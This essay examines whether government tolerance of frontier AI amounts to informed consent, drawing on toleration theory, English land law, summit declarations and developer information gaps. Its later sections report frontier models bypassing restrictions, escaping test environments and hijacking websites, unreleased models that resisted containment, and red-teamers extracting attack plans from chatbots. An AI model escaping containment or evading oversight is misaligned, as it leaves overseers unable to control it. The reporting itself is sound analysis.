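# Is Government Tolerance of Frontier AI Informed, and Does It Amount to Consent?

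## What would it mean for governments to tolerate frontier AI knowingly?

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI systems. Governments have warned publicly that such systems could cause catastrophic harm, most prominently in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, and the companies have kept building them. If officials understand the danger and could stop the work but let it continue, they may have consented to the risk, and perhaps the public has consented through them. Whether they have depends partly on who in government knew what and on what counts as consent.

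### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The most capable models change every few months, so lawmakers have looked for a fixed measure, and California chose computing power. Its statute, usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion), counting any later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models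 behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, and may need a law of their own.

Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the US federal government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. It can also mislead, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far beyond human ability, while a US office with the phrase in its title may deal with any kind of AI.

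Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or the loss of human control. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report divides risks into three categories: misuse, where someone sets out to do harm with an AI system; malfunction, where the system itself goes wrong; and systemic risk, which comes from AI's spread through society. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more exactly. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm must be foreseeable and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1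 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model might cause it by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

Fifty casualties is far short of human extinction, a risk that the heads of the leading AI companies have acknowledged many times, according to a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. An official can accept that frontier AI might contribute to a terrible accident without ever having considered that it might kill everyone. That official knows of "catastrophic risk" in the Californian sense but has made no decision about the risk of extinction.

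### The landlord and the workshop

Suppose a landlord rents the ground floor of her building to a metalworker, who keeps gas cylinders beside his welding bench. Three families live upstairs. The landlord knows about the cylinders and thinks they are dangerous. Her lease allows her to end the tenancy because of them, but she decides to leave things as they are.

The landlord tolerates the workshop under the three conditions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: she judges it negatively, has the power to stop it, and deliberately refrains. The philosopher Rainer Forst sets out different conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*. First, she must object to the workshop, since otherwise she is indifferent to it or approves of it. Second, she must have reasons for accepting it that outweigh her objection without cancelling it. She still thinks the cylinders are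 dangerous, but she also wants the rent, or believes that a man should be free to earn his living. Third, there must be a limit, perhaps a second row of cylinders, at which the reasons for stepping in would outweigh her reasons for accepting it. A government that tolerates frontier AI in Forst's sense therefore has some idea, even an unstated one, of how much danger would be too much.

The two encyclopedias disagree about whether toleration requires power. Forst requires that toleration be voluntary, because a person who merely endures what she cannot change is not tolerating it. But he denies that the tolerant must be able to interfere effectively, because a powerless minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others even given the chance. Power is required in one older version of the idea, which he calls the permission conception, where an authority that could interfere lets a minority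 live as it wishes, on terms the authority sets. This version is closest to the relationship between a state and the companies under its jurisdiction, so "tolerance" here means deliberately leaving alone something one objects to and has the power to stop.

The landlord's inaction would not be tolerance if the facts were different. If she had never looked past the front door, she would be ignorant. If she had seen the cylinders and did not care, she would be indifferent. If she admired the workshop and thought talk of explosions silly, she would approve of it. Many politicians are enthusiastic about AI, but this does not show whether they tolerate its risks, since someone can value the product and still object to the danger. An official who thinks the danger is imaginary, however, has nothing to tolerate. Motive may also matter. *Toleration* (Cohen, 2013) argues that someone who holds back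 out of laziness or fear, with no principled reason, is not tolerating at all. That test is stricter than the one used here, but it is relevant when a government does not act because acting would be unpopular or difficult.

Partial knowledge is more common than either ignorance or full knowledge. The landlord has seen the cylinders, but only the tenant knows how many there are and that one valve leaks. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision holds relevant facts that the other lacks. The landlord tolerates the workshop as she pictures it, and the real one may be much worse.

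Acquiescence is inaction that others may treat as acceptance because the situation called for a response. English land law defines it precisely. In *R (on the application of Barkas) v North Yorkshire County Council* (2014), a UK Supreme Court case about a playing field in Whitby, Lord Neuberger quoted Fry J, who in 1881 could not imagine acquiescence unless the landowner knew what others were doing, had the power to stop them or sue, and did not use it. If people use land openly for twenty years, without force or permission, and the owner does not warn them off, they can gain a legal right to continue, and the owner can no longer stop them.

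In the same judgment, Lord Neuberger adopted a textbook's rule that permission requires some positive act by the owner, while acquiescence requires only passive toleration. The landlord would give permission if she wrote a note saying "cylinders allowed until March". She might also give it through a settled practice, such as inspecting the workshop every month and renewing the lease each time. Permission in this sense is an act or settled practice by which an authority lets a particular thing go ahead.

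Authorizing the workshop goes further still, because she puts her own authority behind it and so shares responsibility for what follows. Courts are slow to infer authorization. In the UK Supreme Court case *Coventry and others v Lawrence and another (No 2)* (2014), noise from a speedway stadium and a motorcycle track reached a bungalow about 850 yards away. The landlords knew what their tenants intended to do there when they let the land. The court held, by three votes to two, that the landlords had neither authorized the nuisance nor taken part in it, because the tenants could have raced without causing one. The two dissenting judges thought the landlords had actively encouraged the nuisance.

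### What consent changes

The tenant owes it to each family upstairs not to expose them to an explosion. Suppose one family knows what is in the cylinders and freely tells him to carry on. He no longer wrongs that family by welding beneath them. If the building burns, they still lose their home, but they cannot complain that he had no right to risk it. Consent matters morally because it removes a complaint that the person at risk would otherwise have. Hurd (2009), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, calls such powers remarkably magical because a mere decision creates and destroys rights and obligations. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, says more soberly that permissive consent releases people from duties. He notes that philosophers still disagree about how informed, free and competent the person must be, and about whether a state of mind is enough or consent needs some outward behaviour. Here,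 informed consent means voluntary authorization by a competent person who has been told, and has understood, the information relevant to the decision.

Tolerating something does not necessarily release anyone from an obligation. The landlord can put up with the cylinders for years and still truthfully say that the tenant had no right to keep them there. The UK Supreme Court took the same view of land, holding that an owner who has knowingly put up with a trespass can still call it unlawful and seek damages, because "a 'tolerated trespasser' is still a trespasser". The position changes only after long use, under special rules.

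Each person can also consent only for themselves. The first family's agreement does not affect the claims of the other two, and neither does the agreement of the landlord, who sleeps elsewhere. Official approval has a similar limit in English law. In an earlier judgment in the speedway dispute, the UK Supreme Court held that it was wrong in principle for a planning authority to be able to take away a neighbour's right to object to a nuisance by granting planning permission, without compensating her. The terms of the permission might still carry some weight, for instance as evidence of what hours of noise are reasonable.

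### Which government?

Unlike the landlord, a government is made up of many people, and the officials who know most about a model often lack the power to stop it.

Heads of government and their staff set the overall course. In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a White House task force on AI. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Security agencies therefore have a central role in AI policy, and they can hold secret findings that the rest of the government never sees.

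Testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine the models themselves. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is unclear who directs the centre, even formally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage it jointly with him, and that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) described a request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*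 (2026), reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Legislators, state officials and foreign governments therefore cannot count on learning what it finds.

California, New York and Illinois have given regulators their own channels of information by enacting laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The voluntary accord that company executives signed at the White House in September 2026, by contrast, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

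Legislators have the broadest power but often the least direct knowledge. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. A page on its website, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, cites an unnamed policy adviser's impression in June 2025 that Congress, with important exceptions, did not seem to believe companies that said outright they were working on superintelligence. This is one person's impression, passed on by campaigners, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but it points to a real difficulty in that people can hear a warning without believing it. Congress has also gained better evidence. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in November 2026 that investigators posing as attackers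 had got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours.

Foreign states share the risks of frontier AI, but most have little power over its development. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, so they have had access to the published science, but hardly any of them could halt a training run in California. Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines.

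### The argument under test

With these terms in place, the case for calling government inaction consent runs as follows.

1. Officials know that frontier AI carries a catastrophic risk.
2. They could stop companies from developing it.
3. They choose not to.
4. When an authority knowingly declines to interfere, that counts as consent.
5. Officials can give that consent on behalf of the public.

If all five hold, the public has consented, through its officials, to the risk.

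A reasonable person might well believe this. Governments have put warnings about AI into signed declarations and laws. They also have ample power to act. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, makes the libertarian complaint that there are few clear limits on Washington's power to sanction AI companies. The restraint looks deliberate too, since Kornbluh quotes President Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. These first three premises closely match Fry's three ingredients of acquiescence, and the law does sometimes hold people's silence against them. The fifth premise also fits ordinary practice, since cities build airports without asking each resident. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains why the medical model of informed consent fits large projects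 badly: if every affected person had a veto, most such projects would be impossible, and with anything less, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. Someone has to decide for everyone, and elected officials have a stronger claim to do so than anyone else.

The first doubt is whether "officials" can be treated as a single group. A testing body may know, a legislature may have the power, and a president may make the choice. Each of the first three premises could then be true of some part of the government without all three being true of any one part. In that case, nobody has knowingly let anything happen in the way the landlord did. The words "They choose not to" may also describe as a choice what is only a legislature's failure to agree on a bill.

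Premise 4 faces a different problem. To tolerate something is to object to it but leave it alone, which on its face is a strange way of agreeing to it. Even a landowner who loses a right through twenty years of silence loses only his own right, not other people's, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5. Häggström sets aside individual vetoes but still thinks the companies need democratic consent, which would take elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understood it. In August 2025 he found neither. Polling suggests that many Americans would not agree to present policy if asked. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a survey in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards.

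A developer could use the argument to defend itself, because the government knew and let it continue, while a critic could use it to accuse the government of complicity. The critic does not need premises 4 and 5. A landlord who knew about the cylinders, could have had them removed and did nothing may be badly at fault when the building burns, whether or not she consented to anything. The developer needs both premises, because only consent that binds the people at risk would remove those people's complaint against the company.

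## What have governments said they know about catastrophic AI risk?

The argument that government inaction amounts to consent assumes that officials know frontier AI carries a catastrophic risk. Governments have provided plenty of evidence on this in declarations, ministerial statements and speeches. It is harder to tell how much officials know, because those who warn that AI could be catastrophic may be expressing anything from a vague worry to a considered judgement.

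The landlord with the metalworker downstairs might know only that gas cylinders can explode. She might also know how it would happen, with a leaking valve beside a welding torch. She might have some idea of the odds in a given year, and she might have set those odds against the rent before renewing the lease. Government statements fall on the same four-step scale:

- **Possibility:** harm could happen.
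- **Mechanism:** there is a particular way it could happen.
- **Likelihood:** it is probable or improbable to some stated degree.
- **Decision:** someone with authority has weighed the risk against the benefits and settled on a course.

The scale measures how far the reasoning has gone, regardless of the size of the harm. A warning that explains how human extinction might happen but doesn't estimate its probability reaches only the mechanism level.

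### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government gathered ministers, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Ministers reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that attendees had learned about the risks from a discussion paper and from demonstrations by Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Attendees agreed that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing", though they differed over which risks should come first.

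Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The signatories agreed that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models.

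The signatories did not commit themselves to any particular probability or scale of catastrophe. "Potential" fits any probability above zero, so a government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and one that put it at one in ten million could both sign. The text does not define "catastrophic", which could cover an incident that kills just over 50 people, as in California's law, or one that kills everyone. The word "extinction" does not appear. However, by including the phrase "either deliberate or unintentional", the signatories accepted that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it.

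They also said briefly that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, so the second phrase refers to systems that escape control because they pursue something else. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

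The signatories wrote that these dangers arise partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". An official who signs this is aware of the danger and knows that there is a gap in the available knowledge. That gap also helps explain why the signatories gave no odds, since nobody can say with confidence how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe without a fair idea of what the model can do.

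The Declaration places the heaviest duty on developers, giving companies that build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe through testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments commit to less. They "encourage" companies to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities, and they "resolve" to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks and to "as appropriate act". The Declaration sets no capability level at which development must stop and no penalty for developers that neglect their responsibility. It could be read as either a protest against the risk or an acceptance of it.

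The Declaration does not reach the last step of the scale either. The signatories favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". This describes how governments should weigh benefits against risks, but does not record whether any of them had done so or what they concluded.

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said in a speech on 26 October that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", which is a loose statement of likelihood. On the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in this group. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of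 their next models. Some governments therefore took a practical step, but it depended on the companies' agreement, not on law.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, national leaders were vaguer about the risks than they had been at Bletchley, but their ministers were more specific. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the texts. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the same ten countries, with the EU, signed a declaration about the "broad range of risks from AI". They repeated that frontier developers have a particular responsibility and supported the new safety institutes, but did not mention catastrophic harm.

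The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Mexico and New Zealand signed it, but China, Brazil and Ireland, which had attended Bletchley, did not. The ministers wrote of "severe risks" where the Bletchley signatories had written "catastrophic", but they explained much more clearly where those risks might come from. They said a model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also "evade human oversight" by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers traced this second danger to a model's "capability or propensity", so they were considering what a system might tend to do as well as what it could do if asked.

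They also acknowledged their own duty much more clearly than the Bletchley text does. They wrote that governments have a role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of commercially or publicly available frontier models within their jurisdictions. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

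Such thresholds would have supplied the limit that Forst's account of toleration requires. The statement's qualifier "absent appropriate mitigations" also means that a government could accept everything the ministers wrote about weapons and deception, and so know about the hazard, but believe that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. Its closing statement dealt largely with access to AI, trust, jobs and energy use, and contained nothing like the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm. China and India signed it, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. At the summit, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that "hand-wringing about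 safety" would not win the AI future. Declining to sign was therefore not in itself a retreat from what both countries had accepted at Bletchley, but Vance's speech showed that the new American administration wanted to give that earlier agreement little weight.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The names of the meetings reflect a shift in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

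### The scientists' reports

The summits also produced a more informative kind of evidence, the International AI Safety Reports led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The UK Parliament heard that all the countries at Bletchley had welcomed the plan for the first report. Ministers at the Seoul summit noted the publication of an interim version and said they looked forward to the final one. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

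These reports show what independent experts have told governments, at the governments' request, but not what governments believe. An official whose country helped advise on the work cannot easily claim that nobody mentioned biological weapons or loss of control. Still, officials may not have read the reports, or may have read them and remained unconvinced.

The 2025 report also went further than the declarations by addressing likelihood, at least for loss of control. The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not pose that danger, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to need attention. A minister who reads this learns that experts have no agreed probability to use in a decision, and that only some of them dismiss the risk.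 AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the agreement about the systems of early 2025 offers little reassurance about those of late 2026.

### Leaders on superintelligence in autumn 2026

By September 2026 the warnings had become much harder for a head of government to miss. Heads of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development, and Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). President Trump replied on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" That last sentence is better evidence for the argument's second premise, that officials could stop the companies,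 than for its first.

A day or so earlier, Trump had called the idea that AI could end humanity "things that won't happen", according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026), a short piece on a minor news site. He also put the American lead over China at roughly a year and used it as his main argument against heavy regulation. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) describes the same attitude after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again urged an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails.

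These remarks come closer to the decision step than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts, because they contain a likelihood, a benefit and a policy. But the stated likelihood is zero, so someone who sincerely holds this view has not accepted a risk of extinction in exchange for a lead over China.

Trump's later statements do not all fit the view that there is nothing to worry about. At the United Nations on 22 September he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which quotes The Hill. He promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Within days, however, he and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree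 to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By the start of October he was dismissing calls to work with China on safety while announcing a voluntary accord with American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Trump's order of 29 September on the new vocabulary, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of super intelligence, is poor evidence about risk. His remark in mid-October is slightly better evidence. The Russian state outlet RT reported in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026) that he had called for AI not to be allowed to become "too super". He thus accepted that AI could become too powerful, but he did not say how this could happen or what would follow.

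The two presidents met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the example that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. A president can oppose global rules and still want a bargain with one rival, but "joint guardrails" are harder to reconcile with the claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a clever president.

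The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had published a more explicit warning on 16 November, in an essay on what might follow an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities. The essay warned that AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a shift in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

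The essay describes a far worse harm than the Bletchley signatories did, but like them it explains how the harm could happen without estimating how likely it is. The governing party's main journal published this warning about human survival while the country's laboratories continued to develop AI. A week later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

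| Statement | Date | Key words or content | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech | October 2023 | "most unlikely but extreme cases" | Likelihood, loosely |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Mechanism |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | May 2024 | "broad range of risks" | None for catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | "severe risks"; "evade human oversight" | Mechanism |
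| International AI Safety Report, advice to governments | January 2025 | Experts divided on loss of control | Likelihood, as a range of opinion |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Access, trust, jobs, energy | None for catastrophic harm |
| Trump on extinction | September 2026 | "things that won't happen" | Likelihood, put at zero |
| Trump on super intelligence | October 2026 | "too super" | Possibility |
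| *Qiushi* essay | November 2026 | Goals at odds with human expectations; threat to survival | Mechanism |
| Xi in Shenzhen | November 2026 | Keep AI under human control | Possibility |
| Trump after Shenzhen | November 2026 | "joint guardrails" | Possibility |

Most of the official statements describe, at most, how AI could cause a catastrophe. None of them weighs a real probability of catastrophe against the benefits of frontier AI and concludes that the risk is worth taking.

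### Do declarations show belief?

One objection is that none of this shows what governments really think. Diplomats negotiate a declaration until everyone can accept it, and countries sign for reasons that have little to do with the contents. The hosts of the Bletchley summit plainly wanted a success. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Sunak called the result a "landmark achievement" and said that Britain was leading the world once again. Fortune (2023) mentioned a flurry of lobbying before the event. It is also easy for governments to endorse a sentence about catastrophe when it doesn't oblige them to act.

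This is a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence of deep concern. But the need for unanimity also suggests that the signatories accepted the wording, since governments as different as those of the United States and China had a chance to remove the word "catastrophic" and didn't. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, said the Declaration showed an international consensus that future developments could bring catastrophic harm "if safety is not made a priority". As a specialist in these risks, he was likely to welcome such a sentence, but Fortune, which was much less impressed by the event, also thought the Declaration was a pretty good snapshot of what the signatories understood.

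What governments did is better evidence of their beliefs than either reading. Britain founded an institute to test frontier models and told Parliament that its work would extend to "the most extreme risks of all", including loss of control. Governments do not usually hire scientists to investigate a danger they do not take literally. Britain's actions therefore show that at least some governments believed catastrophe was possible and worth investigating. They may still have thought it unlikely, just as people insure against fires they do not expect. Britain's actions are also weak evidence of what the other signatories believed, especially those that signed and did little else.

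### Does knowledge survive an election?

The second objection is that the governments that accepted the Bletchley Declaration for the United States and Britain, led by Biden and Sunak, have since left office. On this view, knowledge belongs to individuals, so a president who took office in January 2025 did not inherit his predecessor's beliefs. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Trump's Anti-Regulation Pitch Is Exactly What the AI Industry Wants to Hear* (2024) called Trump's own ideas about advanced AI during the 2024 campaign a "confused mishmash".

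Some knowledge does outlast the people who acquired it, because states keep files and staff. New Zealand joined the Declaration after Sunak had left office, and his successors kept the text up to date. The UK's testing institute also survived the change of government, under a slightly different name. The Trump administration likewise kept CAISI running, which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. A new minister or president can ask these bodies what they have found, but until they learn the answers, they are not in the same position as someone who already knows them.

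Trump had also heard of the most extreme danger before he took office, independently of anything he inherited. In the June 2024 podcast interview in which he spoke of "super-duper AI", he called deepfakes "scary" and mentioned people who say that AI will take over the human race. By September 2026 he was replying in public to people who warned of this danger, and his dismissal of their warnings shows that he had heard them.

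This answers the claim that the knowledge was lost when the administration changed, but it exposes a different weakness in the first premise. The new president had heard that people fear extinction and, at least in September, said the fear was mistaken. If an official in his own testing centre disagrees with him, the premise holds for that official but not for the president.

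## What do developers know that governments do not?

An official in a government testing centre may take the danger more seriously than the president does and still know far less about a particular model than the engineers who trained it. Officials may not have heard about a problem with the model, and so may think the risk they are tolerating is milder than it is.

### The general danger is no secret

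AI companies have not hidden the possibility of disaster. In September 2026, someone leaked the prospectus that Anthropic had prepared for selling its shares to the public. According to Reuters' account, relayed by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is a poor guide to how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, because lawyers fill a prospectus with every conceivable danger to protect the company from lawsuits. Still, officials who follow the news could have learned from it that the company acknowledges the possibility.

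Employees have been just as open. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that progress might run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. In August the industry warned of cyberattacks in another open letter, and the campaign group Public Citizen accused it of hypocrisy for doing so after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

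An official who reads these warnings learns that a disaster is possible, but nothing about the state of any particular model.

### Six kinds of private information

Decision-relevant information means facts that would change a decision if the person deciding knew them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, used the term for what developers could tell governments, and their list has aged well although the models have changed a great deal. They sorted the information into three groups:

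- **Development and deployment:** current and coming training runs, with their computing power, data and methods, and the uses a company has in mind for a model.
- **Risks and harms:** test results, signs of dangerous abilities, and incidents, including the near misses that public incident databases did not track.
- **Mitigations:** safeguards and company procedures, including the occasions when those procedures failed or the company never adopted them.

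Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share commercially sensitive details of training only with governments. Developers would share other reported information with governments, independent experts, and other developers that report in return. Three of the ten authors worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

Two more kinds of information have since turned out to matter: what a company's staff have objected to and how dangerous the company thinks its models are. That makes six, counting the kinds within each group separately.

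| Kind | What is usually public | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of unreleased models | Feats the company chooses to announce | The full range of abilities, and how far they exceed those of released models |
| Incidents | Cases that a company, victim or tester has reported | Cases still under investigation, and details that would expose a victim |
| Failed safeguards | Failure rates for released models | Failures in unreleased models, and weaknesses the company has yet to fix |
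| Staff objections | Open letters and leaks to journalists | Emails, meetings and management's answers |
| Training plans | Announced pauses and general promises | The size, timing, data and methods of coming runs |
| Estimates of danger | Published risk reports | Internal disagreement, and working estimates for models still in training |

Companies sometimes brief officials in confidence, so the government may know facts that the public does not. The right-hand column therefore shows the most that officials could be missing, and some of them may know much of it.

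### Unreleased models and training plans

Every major model spends months inside the company before the public sees it. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Companies had a respectable reason for the delay, since safety testing takes time, but they also had a commercial one. A model that speeds up a company's research may be worth more as a private tool than as a product, so internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model inside the company, can last a long time whether or not the model is released. The commentary described policymakers as "flying blind". CAISI tested models for national security risks before release, but only when companies volunteered them, and it did not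 routinely examine earlier stages of development.

By November 2026 the gap was alarming people inside the companies. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make them even harder for outsiders to examine.

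Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But two dozen sources is a lot, and in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. There is also public evidence that the models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone could infer from the proof that Anthropic's private models were extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not how well they would plan a cyberattack or how easily their testers could contain them.

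Companies disclose even less about what they intend to train next. In September OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the early stages of training for a recent model to improve security. Officials do not learn from such announcements what abilities the company expected the training to produce, or what evidence would persuade it to start again. Those facts matter most to a government that might want to intervene, because once training has finished, somebody can steal or misuse the model.

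### Incidents

Two months before the report on unreleased models, Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed restrictions, escaped from test environments and hijacked websites, among other things. Many of these incidents had not become public.

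That number includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the company. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate still produces a high count. Anthropic designed one set of tests so that Claude Opus 5.5 could not finish its task without escaping, and the model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 attempts. Officials mainly lacked a breakdown of how many attempts succeeded, against whom, and with which models.

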